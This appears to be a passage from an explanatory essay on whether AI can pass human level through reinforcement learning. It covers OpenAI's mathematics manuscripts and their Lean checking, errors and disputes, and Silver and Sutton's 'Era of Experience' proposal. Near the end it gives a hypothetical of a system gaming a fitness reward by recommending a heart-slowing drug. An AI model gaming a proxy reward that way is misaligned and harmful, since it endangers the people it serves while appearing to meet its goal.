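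Checking has been much slower. OpenAI supplied Lean proofs for many results, which means a computer can check every step. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), published on 29 November, reports that about 42% of the main results have such a proof. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 papers in his field and found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*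 (2026).

A Lean proof can leave questions open. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't match the argument in the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem. OpenAI later claimed a result about the Yang–Mills theory in physics, but has withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of physicists examines it.

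If even a modest share of these results holds up, a system trained partly on human text can solve problems that no human had solved. That would meet the stricter of the two standards for going past human level. How much reinforcement learning contributed is unclear, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed how it trained the model. Long searches for each answer may also account for much of the success. The Navier–Stokes solution, for example, took 88 hours, plus another 17 for formalization and checking. The model's success rate can't be worked out from the number of manuscripts, and Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve.

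### The human data that remains

AlphaGo Zero needed only its design and the rules of Go from people. Language models trained by reinforcement learning still use human data at several stages, starting with pretraining on human text. For the reinforcement learning stage, Khatri and colleagues used about 53,000 mathematics problems with answers. A model that writes proofs in Lean also relies on definitions and theorems that people have spent years formalizing.

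Research results can draw on recent human work too. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who were working on Navier–Stokes, allege that OpenAI accessed their data and used their ideas, and that OpenAI denies this.

With reinforcement learning, a model still needs human text, but the text only has to give it enough skill to succeed occasionally. Practice can then make success common. Nobody has measured the minimum amount of text this requires, and it can't be calculated from the Chinchilla equation, which predicts only loss.

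### The Era of Experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argue in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that experience will overtake human data as the main source of progress. They think models in mathematics, programming and science are close to exhausting what human data can teach them, and that new discoveries lie outside that data. A system that acts in the world generates its own data, which improves as the system improves. They cite AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that began with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

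In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver and Richard Sutton expect future systems to learn over months or years from the consequences of their actions, with rewards based on measurements such as exam results or the strength of a material. A person could set a goal such as getting fitter, and the system would combine heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward, then correct it over time using the person's feedback. If this works, the stock of human text would limit only how capable a system is when it starts learning from experience.

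Researchers have founded companies on similar ideas. Silver left DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to build systems that learn from their own experience. Periodic Labs, where one of Khatri's co-authors works, is building automated laboratories to test a system's scientific ideas by experiment.

The main objection is that most valuable work has no quick, reliable check. A company may wait years to learn whether a strategy was sound, and it can't replay those years with a different one. Experiments give reliable answers, but slowly. A laboratory that ran 100 a day would need 134 years to run as many experiments as AlphaGo Zero played games in three days. Quicker substitutes can be gamed. For example, a system rewarded for lowering heart rate as a measure of fitness might recommend a drug that slows the heart without making anyone fitter.

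Supporters can reply that a system doesn't need a check for every task if skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to others. The evidence is mixed. Cheng and colleagues found that training on mathematics always improved performance in mathematics, but its effect on other subjects depended on the model. When two models were trained on the same problems, their scores on many other tests moved in opposite directions. A learned simulation could reduce the resources needed for practice, but its errors would affect the training.

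Mathematics is close to the best case for learning from experience, because a computer can check a formal proof in full. Yet more than half of OpenAI's main results had no formal proof nearly two months after their release, and experts have found some of the papers almost impossible to read. In fields without a proof checker, the difficulty of judging which attempts succeeded may limit progress before a shortage of text or compute does.
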